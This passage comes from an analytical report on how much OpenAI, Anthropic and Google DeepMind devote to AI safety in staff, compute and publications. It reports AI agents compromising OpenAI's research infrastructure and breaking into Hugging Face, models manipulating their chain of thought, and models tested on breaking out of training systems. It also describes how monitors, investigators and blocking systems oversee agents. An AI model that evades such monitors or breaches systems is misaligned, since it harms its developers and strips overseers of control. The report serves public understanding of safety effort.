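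It is less certain what OpenAI did. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites one unnamed person as saying that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure. OpenAI's spokesperson spoke of heavy investment in security but, in the remarks quoted, did not confirm the figure. The total number of production engineers is unknown, so a quarter could mean 50 people if there are 200 or 250 if there are 1,000.

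Which definition these moves fit depends on what the companies mean by their terms. Anthropic uses "alignment" in the usual sense, but it uses "security" to mean preventing the sabotage and manipulation of its models as well as their theft. Its safeguards organisation builds infrastructure, puts safety mechanisms into products and maintains the rules for users, so much of its work is operational.

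| Move in 2026 | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April: about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | None | Those protecting models | All, if privacy counts as safety |
| Anthropic, spring: unstated number of researchers to safeguards and security | Only those researching ways to block mass-casualty misuse | Most | All |
| Anthropic, autumn: dozens of technical staff, then more than 100 others, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Those doing research on catastrophic risk | Most | All |
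| OpenAI, August: reportedly a quarter of production engineers to security infrastructure | None | Those protecting models | All |

Under the narrow definition, only the autumn moves could change the count much, and Anthropic has not published how many of the people moving do research on catastrophic risk. If 130 people move in all and half of them do such research, that would be 65 people, more than the 40 McAleese credited to the whole company in 2025. If a tenth do, it would be 13, and a careful count of researchers should leave out the rest.

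Even an exact count of the staff a company moved wouldn't show how many people work on safety in total. Anthropic's 150 engineers could have joined 50 people already working on security, reliability and privacy, or 500. The figures also don't subtract people who left safety-related work during the same months. Anthropic says that the security effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary. Some of the research it displaced may have been safety research, so the narrow count could have fallen while the wide one rose by 150.

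How moving people into safety work affects the safety share depends on their previous jobs. A product engineer who moves to security raises safety's share of all employees under the wide definition but may not change its share of research staff. A pretraining researcher who moves to alignment research adds one person to safety and takes one from capabilities, but capabilities research doesn't necessarily slow in proportion. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers credited much of the speed-up to help from AI.

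Companies also choose which moves to publicise and when. Amodei's essay came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not treat the delay and the reassignments as a disaster. Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much the company had given up. One counted the transfer of researchers from capabilities to safety as one of several sacrifices. Another wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the company gave up less than it seemed to by moving pretraining staff, because they had less to do until January.

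A third reader thought a fake pause would bring out a whistleblower. That is a fair reason to believe Anthropic moved well over 100 people, since hundreds of colleagues would know if it hadn't. It is weaker evidence of how many of them went on to do safety research, because honest employees could describe the same job differently.

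## Computing power promised and given to safety

Staff counts don't include computing power, and a team that can't get enough of it has to run smaller experiments or drop them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given figures for the share of compute for safety. Most fall between 5% and 20%, but they can't be compared directly because they are shares of very different totals and the companies count different work as safety.

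### What OpenAI promised in 2023

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The headline of Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, shortens this, as many people have. The full wording promises much less, because it covers only the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

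"Secured to date" limits the total to what OpenAI had in July 2023, so nothing it bought or rented later counts. "Secured" is also vague: Kahn takes it to mean the computing resources available at the time, but it could include capacity that OpenAI had contracted for and not yet received, which would make the promise larger.

The phrase "over the next four years" is even less clear. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

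A hypothetical company has 100 units of compute in July 2023 and promises 20% of them to safety. On the generous reading, the safety team gets 20 units for four years. On the 5%-a-year reading, it gets 5 units for four years, which adds up to a fifth of what the original 100 units can do in one year. The table shows these amounts as a share of the company's total compute if that total doubles or triples every year.

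| July | Stock, doubling | 20 units | 5 units | Stock, tripling | 20 units | 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2027 | 1,600 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 8,100 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If the stock grows smoothly and doubles every year, the 20 units come to 3.7% of all the computing the company does in those four years, and the 5 units come to 0.9%. With annual tripling, the shares are 1.1% and 0.3%, and the company keeps its promise in all four cases.

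Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier. The world's supply also grew over that year, so OpenAI's compute must have grown even faster.

The Superalignment team wanted to learn how to control the most capable models, and experiments on those models need more compute as the models grow. A fixed amount of compute might have been enough for a team of a few dozen people at first, but an amount that was enough for ten large experiments in 2023 might be enough for only one or two in 2026.

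### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far smaller than promised. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment.

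The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. People who leave in frustration may also remember refusals better than approvals. But Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said much the same publicly when he resigned: "Sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources agreed and said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and staff forced the board to take Altman back. Another source disagreed only about the timing, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

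The stronger evidence that OpenAI treated safety worse than other research is that it turned down requests from a team still far below the computing power it had been promised. The refusals alone don't show this, because chips were scarce and Kahn gives no refusal rate for other teams.

Kahn's sources gave no figure for the computing power the team received, but The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that it was 1 to 2%. If that is a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023, the team received between a twentieth and a tenth of the promised 20%, at least on the generous reading. If it is a share of what the company had at the time the team was using it, the shortfall could be smaller. In the example above, if the stock of computing power triples every year, 5 units make up 2% of it by May 2024, when OpenAI closed the team. The top of The New Yorker's range would then match the 5%-a-year reading.

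A share of 1 or 2% is also consistent with the promise if it is read as providing most of the compute in the fourth year. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had not yet broken its promise, since the four years run until July 2027. That argument is harder to accept because the team no longer exists. OpenAI could in principle give the rest of the compute to the researchers it moved to other teams, but it would then be unclear which work the promise covered.

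In December 2023, the team published a well-known set of experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. But one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### A different promise in 2024

Later in 2024, after closing the team, Altman restated the commitment as 20% of compute for safety "across the entire company". He kept the percentage but changed almost all the other terms.

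The money and chips no longer had to go to the Superalignment team or to the problem it studied. That team's work clearly fit the narrow definition of safety spending, while safety across a whole company can include anything that fits the wide one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already signalled such a change in their reply to Leike that May. According to Kahn, they emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make later, more powerful models safe.

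The new promise also omits the words "secured to date", so it most naturally means 20% of whatever compute the company has at the time, which is far more than a fifth of the 2023 stock. It therefore requires more compute than the old promise but is much looser about what counts toward the 20%.

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and uses 600 to serve customers. It uses 48 units for filters that check customers' requests and the model's answers, 60 for training models to behave well, 40 for monitoring its own agents, 30 for testing new models and 22 for research into controlling more advanced ones. Safety gets 200 units in total, or 20% of the company's compute, but only 2.2% goes to research that clearly fits the narrow definition. If all the training and testing counted too, the share would be 11.2%.

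### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

In August 2026, 20% came up again with a third meaning. OpenAI extended its monitoring to much more of its internal work because its agents broke into Hugging Face that July and early tests suggested that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. It estimated that the extra monitoring added roughly 20% to "the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

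The monitoring starts with small programs called classifiers, which check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. When a classifier detects something suspicious, it passes the case to an automated investigator, which examines the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a serious breach, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

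In August this covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models used tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August OpenAI added Astra's inference. Help Net Security describes the addition as all of Astra's inference that involved tools. OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute this was.

Without that number, the 20% can't be converted to a share of OpenAI's total compute, but it does set an upper limit. Monitoring takes up 2% of the total if the monitored inference takes up a tenth, and 10% if it takes up half. Even if OpenAI did nothing except run models and monitor them, monitoring would use 20 units of every 120, or about 17%. So monitoring's share of OpenAI's compute must be below 20%, and it is probably far below, because some computing, such as pretraining, involves little or no inference to monitor.

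The 20% figure is easy to misread. The full headline of *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, says that AI companies already devote 20% of their resources to the problem. But the article explains that OpenAI did not claim to spend 20% of its chips, budget or researchers on alignment.

OpenAI has since widened the monitoring to most internal and external uses of its frontier models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). That would raise the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to monitoring even if the overhead stayed at 20%. But the overhead varies with the task, and the August estimate may not hold for a chatbot answering customers.

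Running the monitors falls under the middle definition, so its cost doesn't belong in a total for research. OpenAI also had its own reasons to pay for monitoring. In July it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service that ran much of its training. Monitoring protects the company from another such incident.

OpenAI may also benefit commercially from some of its spending on monitoring. It told The Register that the August overhead reflected internal research and that it would not pass the cost on to customers. In the same week, it previewed a separate system that looks for serious abuse by customers while letting businesses keep their strict privacy terms, which is a selling point. It also asked California to use its frontier AI law to require monitoring during training and evaluation. If the state agreed, rivals would have to pay for similar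 monitoring, and OpenAI's voluntary cost would become an ordinary cost of complying with the law.

Monitoring produces some knowledge that researchers can use, because it records how models misbehave in real work. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that OpenAI promised in September to publish regular accounts of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released six at once. But the compute spent on watching a billion routine actions is mostly an operating cost, just as a hospital's spending on blood tests is not medical research even though researchers may later study the results.

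The 20% also doesn't show how much protection OpenAI gets. Part of the system reads a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this is becoming less reliable. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he says models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without putting it into words. If he is right, OpenAI may need a larger overhead next year to catch the same things.

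The 20% monitoring overhead also leaves out other safety costs. OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break out of its training systems, to test whether the barriers hold. It has also rebuilt research systems and isolated risky code, and Help Net Security reports that meeting the new standards caused significant costs and delays.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic came closer to publishing a safety share. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies measure how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate compute. The compute measure was meant mainly to show what drives the development of more capable models, but it came with a figure for safety.

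Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For research and development driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Soni reports the same figures.

Two other news reports describe the figures differently. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that between 6 and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This probably combines the compute figures with a separate part of Anthropic's announcement about how it monitors its agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the same 6% for safety but describes the 12% as the share of research compute used by AI-driven research, with no connection to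 safety.

The version in Mint and Soni is more likely to be right. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also gives it, and even in Ghaffary's wording both numbers are safety shares for different kinds of research. But the reports all draw on one announcement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be. Of the two numbers, only the 6% is safe to use without a warning.

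If the 12% is a safety share, AI-driven research can't have used more than about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. At half, it would account for the entire 6% overall safety share, leaving nothing for safety in the other half. It almost certainly used less, because people at Anthropic also ran safety experiments that week. If it used a quarter, for example, the remaining three quarters would have a safety share of 4%. The safety share could be higher in AI-driven work because AI agents are especially useful for safety experiments, or because safety researchers were quicker to hand work to them. One week of data isn't enough to tell which.

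Anthropic called its estimates conservative because it classified compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. For example, if 6% of research compute was for safety, 84% was for capabilities and 10% served both about equally, this rule would put the safety share at 6%. Splitting the shared compute in half would raise it to 11%. These figures are only an illustration, since the size of Anthropic's actual overlap is not public.

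The 6% figure could also be too high. Anthropic decided which of its own projects mainly advance safety, and its reputation for safety gives it a reason to be generous. It would presumably count training a classifier that blocks weapons requests, and it might also count making a model more honest, which customers want too. If it did, the amount for catastrophic-risk research alone would be lower than 6%.

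The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research compute, not of all its compute. The company's stock-market filing shows that most of its compute goes to research and development, so if July was typical, the 6% is between 3 and 6% of all compute. This range excludes safety systems that run on customers' requests, which belong under the middle or wide definition.

A single week may not be typical. If safety experiments use 6 units of compute a week and capabilities research uses 94, safety's share is 6%. If capabilities research then falls to 54 units for a few weeks after a large training run ends, safety's share rises to 10% without any extra safety experiments. Dario Amodei's decision in November to delay Anthropic's next pretraining run might raise the share in a later sample in the same way, so a rise in the published share would need to be checked against the amount of compute used for safety.

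Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on human expertise. Designing a new test for deception may take months of thought and few chips, while a capabilities researcher uses thousands. A company that gives safety 6% of its compute could therefore have a larger share of its research staff working on it. The warning may matter less as researchers hand more work to AI agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 a year per researcher, though it costs OpenAI less to provide. A safety researcher who uses agents at that rate needs a substantial compute budget even for work that used to need only a laptop.

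Anthropic reported its monitoring separately in the same announcement. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An online monitor checked every action before it took place and blocked about one in 47,000. It made more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked over 21,000 actions. A second system reviewed agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which went to people. These figures give some idea of how much Anthropic monitors, but not of what the monitoring costs or whether Anthropic counted any of that cost in the 6%.

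If it did, the part left for safety research is smaller. If it didn't, Anthropic's total compute for safety in the middle sense is larger than the 6% of research compute suggests. So Anthropic's 6% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, and the two figures don't show that OpenAI does more than three times as much.

### Compute that OpenAI moved in 2026

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave a third kind of figure when he told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5 to 10% of its compute from training new models to safety. This sounds closest to the 2023 promise, because it is a share of the company's compute and Chen mentioned no overhead formula for safety.

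However, the figure measures only the change in safety's share of computing power. If safety used 2% before, it would now use 7 to 12%. If it used 10%, it would now use 15 to 20%, and 20% would meet Altman's 2024 version of the promise. The figure doesn't show which starting share is closer to the real one.

The amount of computing would be large for any research group outside the biggest companies. If Chen meant a share of all OpenAI's compute, it would be 87,000 to 174,000 H100 equivalents, based on Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025. If he meant a share of training compute, it would be smaller.

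Monitoring alone could explain the whole transfer. At an overhead of 20%, OpenAI would use 5% of its compute on monitoring if it monitored a quarter of everything it ran, and 10% if it monitored half. Much of the transferred compute may instead have gone to alignment experiments, which would be a big increase in research under the narrow definition. An outsider can't tell which happened from a single percentage.

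OpenAI's data show why a cut in training doesn't automatically lead to more safety work. On 7 August the company moved Astra into more secure environments because of its possible cyber capabilities, and many Astra workloads had to stop until staff upgraded the systems they ran on. In the following week the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

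Those three percentages imply a rough split of the compute. For a 17.2% rise in other models' compute to replace 85% of a 59.2% fall in Astra-class compute, the other models must have started with nearly three times as much. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the allocation that OpenAI analysed. The restrictions cut Astra-class compute by about 15% of the total, other models' compute rose by about 13% of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%.

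OpenAI presented this as evidence that compute moves to other valuable uses when new controls arrive. The Next Web's reporter was less impressed, pointing out that the restriction was applied inside a company that wanted it to work. Both readings are fair. The restriction probably made Astra safer to develop, but it did little to reduce total research computing.

Some of the moved compute may also have gone to safety, since OpenAI sorted the workloads by model, not by purpose, and the work on other models may have included safety experiments. The company was running smaller training jobs and evaluations at the time, partly to test its safeguards. The restriction could equally have reduced safety work, because alignment researchers studying Astra needed access to it too. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments, which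 suggests that the company recognised the problem.

OpenAI described its summer slowdown as limited. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but it did not pause all research, training or products. The delays left chips free, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to use them for other work.

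### Who can check the figures

Compute is easier to check than most other signs of a company's priorities, at least in principle, because data centres keep records of the jobs their chips run. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor figures such as the compute split. That could bring its self-reported 6% closer to an audited number.

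Anthropic also thinks other AI companies could regularly publish comparable measurements, though it concedes the industry has no standard method. Without one, each company can decide whether to count monitoring, how to treat work with two purposes, and which week to report.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more systematic approach. Each company would log every workload and the GPU-hours it used (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran), along with details such as the type of work, the user and the model. The company would then classify the work as capabilities or non-capabilities and publish the result. Their example log labels monitoring separately from research and development, so it would be clear whether a safety figure included it.

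Their two example disclosures, which use made-up numbers, show the same problem as Astra on a larger scale. In one, a company that doesn't slow down uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. In the other, a company that does slow down uses 20% for capabilities research and 51% for serving customers, leaving 29% for everything else, only part of which would be safety research. A company could therefore cut capabilities research heavily and use most of the freed compute to serve its existing models to customers.

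Companies could still abuse the categories. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure to slow down would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6 percentage points of a company's compute, the audit could confirm a fall in capabilities research from 66% to 20%. But the error would be as large as the entire share of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety, so the audit could miss a doubling of safety research, or its disappearance.

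## Safety's share of published research

Anyone can count the papers AI companies publish, even if the companies keep their staff lists and compute logs private. By one count, safety and reliability make up about 16% of the generative-AI papers from five large companies, and by another, safety makes up about 2% of AI papers worldwide. Both figures are better evidence of what gets published than of what gets funded.

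### Three companies' publications, sorted by title

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a short analysis on a personal website, is the study that addresses frontier developers most directly. It was written to test a common belief among people who work on AI safety that Anthropic devotes more of its resources to safety than Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

A program collected titles and dates from the three companies' websites. It found 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. One of Google's Gemini language models then estimated, from each title alone, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The safety probability was then rounded to a yes or a no, so a title with a 45% chance of being about safety counted the same as one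 with a 2% chance.

The last step was a spline regression for each company, which fits a line of connected straight segments to the probability that something published on a given date is about safety. The method assumes that this probability changes gradually. Each line has 90% confidence intervals.

Anthropic's safety share fell over the period, a trend the author called "very robust". OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The post plots the shares as curves without giving percentages. The author concluded that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to the 2023 era, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

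That conclusion rests on little data. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year. If a company published 12 posts in a year and four were about safety, the 90% interval for safety's share would run from about 16% to 57%. Fitting a line through several years narrows the interval somewhat, but the author acknowledged that the companies' intervals overlapped or nearly did.

The author also warned that a company blog and a paper index are not comparable, because a blog shows what a company wants the public to notice, while an index also lists ordinary papers. The author therefore thought Google DeepMind's share was closer to how its researchers divide their time, and suspected that OpenAI was more selective than Anthropic about what it posted.

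The decline in Anthropic's safety share may not be real. The company publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which the program did not search, and the author agreed that a second version should include it. Suppose Anthropic's main blog had 30 posts in a year, 10 of them about safety, and the alignment blog had another 20. The safety share would be 33% on the main blog and 60% on the two together. The author also suggested that the share fell because product teams, such as the one behind Anthropic's coding tool, had become more vocal.

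The author called the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) a much better version of the same exercise. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has seven experts grade nine companies. Technical safety research is one of 37 indicators and shares the "existential safety" domain with strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers. The experts give each domain a single grade and weight the indicators as they see fit. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in that domain, and Google DeepMind got a D. Unlike a count of titles, the grades can reflect that one paper matters more than another, but they don't show how much safety research a company does.

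### Counts by research institutes

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted safety papers from the same three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it was on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They checked each title and abstract by hand and counted 80 papers. They had first published a total of 61 because a fault in their code excluded relevant papers. The 31% increase is a reason to be wary of any total that relies on a program to find the papers.

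They didn't count capabilities papers, so the 80 can't be turned into a share. They do show what kind of safety research the companies published:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 |
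| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The more recent *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, lists 21 safety outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. Safety's share of Anthropic's research could still be falling, since a company can publish more safety work every year while its other publications grow faster. The reviewers say they list only some outputs, mostly work that is easy to write up as a paper.

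*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* calculates the share of generative-AI papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that were on safety and reliability. A language model put 383 of the 2,157 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 in that category, or about 18%. When papers were weighted by authorship, so that one with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI, the share was 16% for the companies and 12% for six leading American universities.

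The 16% mainly reflects Google's papers. After the adjustment, Google DeepMind, which in this dataset includes the rest of Google, had 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers, while OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic 62. The definition of safety is also close to the wide one, since it includes bias and ordinary reliability as well as alignment.

### Safety's share of all AI papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, studied safety's share of all AI research. No accepted definition of safety research existed, so ETO wrote a very broad one and trained a machine-learning model to find matching articles in a database of hundreds of millions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated the total at about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew 312% over those years, but AI research as a whole also grew. ETO's first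 analysis gave the same 2%, as Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in April 2024.

The model sometimes mislabels other articles as safety research, and the count excludes articles published only in Chinese. ETO's more recent data covers 2019 to 2024 but doesn't include safety's overall share of research. In that data, American organisations account for 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 56,000.

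Safety's 2% share of AI papers mostly reflects work by universities and companies other than frontier developers, and many of the AI papers counted have nothing to do with frontier models. The ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data wrote fewer than 1,800 between them, about 3% of all the safety articles. Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, is on that list with 93 articles. OpenAI and Anthropic are not, probably in part because they publish much of their research on their own websites.

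Safety's share has risen much faster at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified every accepted paper by its title and abstract, and safety made up 0.3% of papers in 2019, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026 (excluding that year's NeurIPS). The safety category covered risks from frontier models and excluded fairness and factual accuracy, so it was narrower than ETO's definition. Most of the growth came from researchers with no link to an established safety organisation or funder, so the growth is weak evidence about what the companies spend.

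### What companies hold back

A developer that publishes a better training method gives it to its competitors. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent and that companies increasingly withhold training code and dataset sizes. Publication by the companies and universities studied in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The paper mentions reports that Google DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and adds that the company has also moved from pure research towards building products.

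Withholding capabilities papers raises safety's share of a company's published research even if nobody does more safety work. If a company publishes 10 safety papers and 90 others one year, then 10 and 45 the next, safety's share rises from 10% to 18%. This could explain some of the small rise at Google DeepMind in the January study.

Companies also withhold safety research, and Delaney and colleagues list several reasons. A paper on how a safeguard works can help people get around it, and work that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, so publishing it would help competitors. Some findings could help foreign governments, and sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues expect the amount withheld to vary by topic, since interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish and some research on resisting attacks isn't. *How Much of AI Labs'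 Research Is Safety?* relays accounts from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that it was getting harder to obtain resources or permission to publish. The chilling effect that Kokotajlo described at OpenAI would also keep safety papers from appearing.

The size of the distortion depends on the two publication rates:

published safety ÷ published other work = (actual safety ÷ actual other work) × (safety's publication rate ÷ the other work's publication rate)

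A company with 10 safety projects and 90 others might publish 60% of the safety projects and 20% of the rest. Safety would then account for 6 of its 24 papers, or 25%. If it published only 10% of the safety projects and still 20% of the rest, the share would be 1 in 19, or about 5%.

By the same formula, the five companies' 16% is consistent with very different shares of safety projects. If safety projects were three times as likely to be published as other projects, they would make up about 6% of the companies' generative-AI projects. If they were half as likely, they would make up about 28%. No company discloses how often either kind of project is published. Safety projects are probably published more often, because a safety paper usually reveals less of commercial value and improves the company's reputation, but how much more often is a guess.

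Even if companies published every project, safety's share of papers could differ from its share of spending, because papers differ enormously in the staff time and compute they take. Adjusting for authorship doesn't correct for this. Some expensive safety work also never becomes a paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* excludes system cards, the documents in which companies report safety tests on a new model, and Delaney and colleagues exclude everything that isn't a paper.

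### Safetywashing

All these counts depend on a judgement about which papers are about safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score, based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is the weighted combination of test results that best separates the models, and it captured about 71% of the variation among them. They then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer, and calculated how closely each ranking matched the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 1 means the models come in the same order, 0 that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 that the order is reversed.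 Ordinary capabilities tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.4 low.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
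| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' capabilities, so a developer could improve them just by training a larger model. On others, such as those for flattery and weapons knowledge, more capable models did worse, so better scores are harder to attribute to increased capability.

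The choice of metric matters too. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of 0.20.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same thing in newer tests of AI agents. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and judge whether each is unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but the proportion of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score.

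Such correlations are unstable when few models are tested. Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.16 had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their strongest results probably hold, but a benchmark near the 0.4 cutoff could easily fall on the other side of it with a different set of models. Wang and colleagues also compared AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, with a separate jailbreak test. The two had a correlation of 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that resistance to misuse is more than a by-product of capability, although both tests score much the same behaviour.

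Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks rather than papers, so their results don't show that half of all safety papers are really capabilities papers. A researcher who compares two training methods on the same model can show a real safety gain even on a benchmark that tracks capabilities, though Ren and colleagues argue that people soon stop holding the model constant. Their study also left out interpretability, which has no well-established benchmarks and accounts for 19 of Delaney and colleagues' 80 papers.

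The result weakens any count based on labels. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. A language model given only the title will often repeat the label the researchers chose. Delaney and colleagues read abstracts, but their largest category, the 31 papers on human feedback, is also the closest to the human-preference benchmarks that track capabilities. Excluding those papers reduces the count from 80 to 49. That probably removes too much, because the category includes research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge, which is near the centre of the narrow definition.

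## What company accounts show about spending

Labelling is less of a problem in company accounts than in papers, because accountants sort spending into standard categories. But safety isn't one of those categories, so accounts show a good deal about frontier developers' total spending and almost nothing directly about their safety spending.

### Total costs at Anthropic and OpenAI

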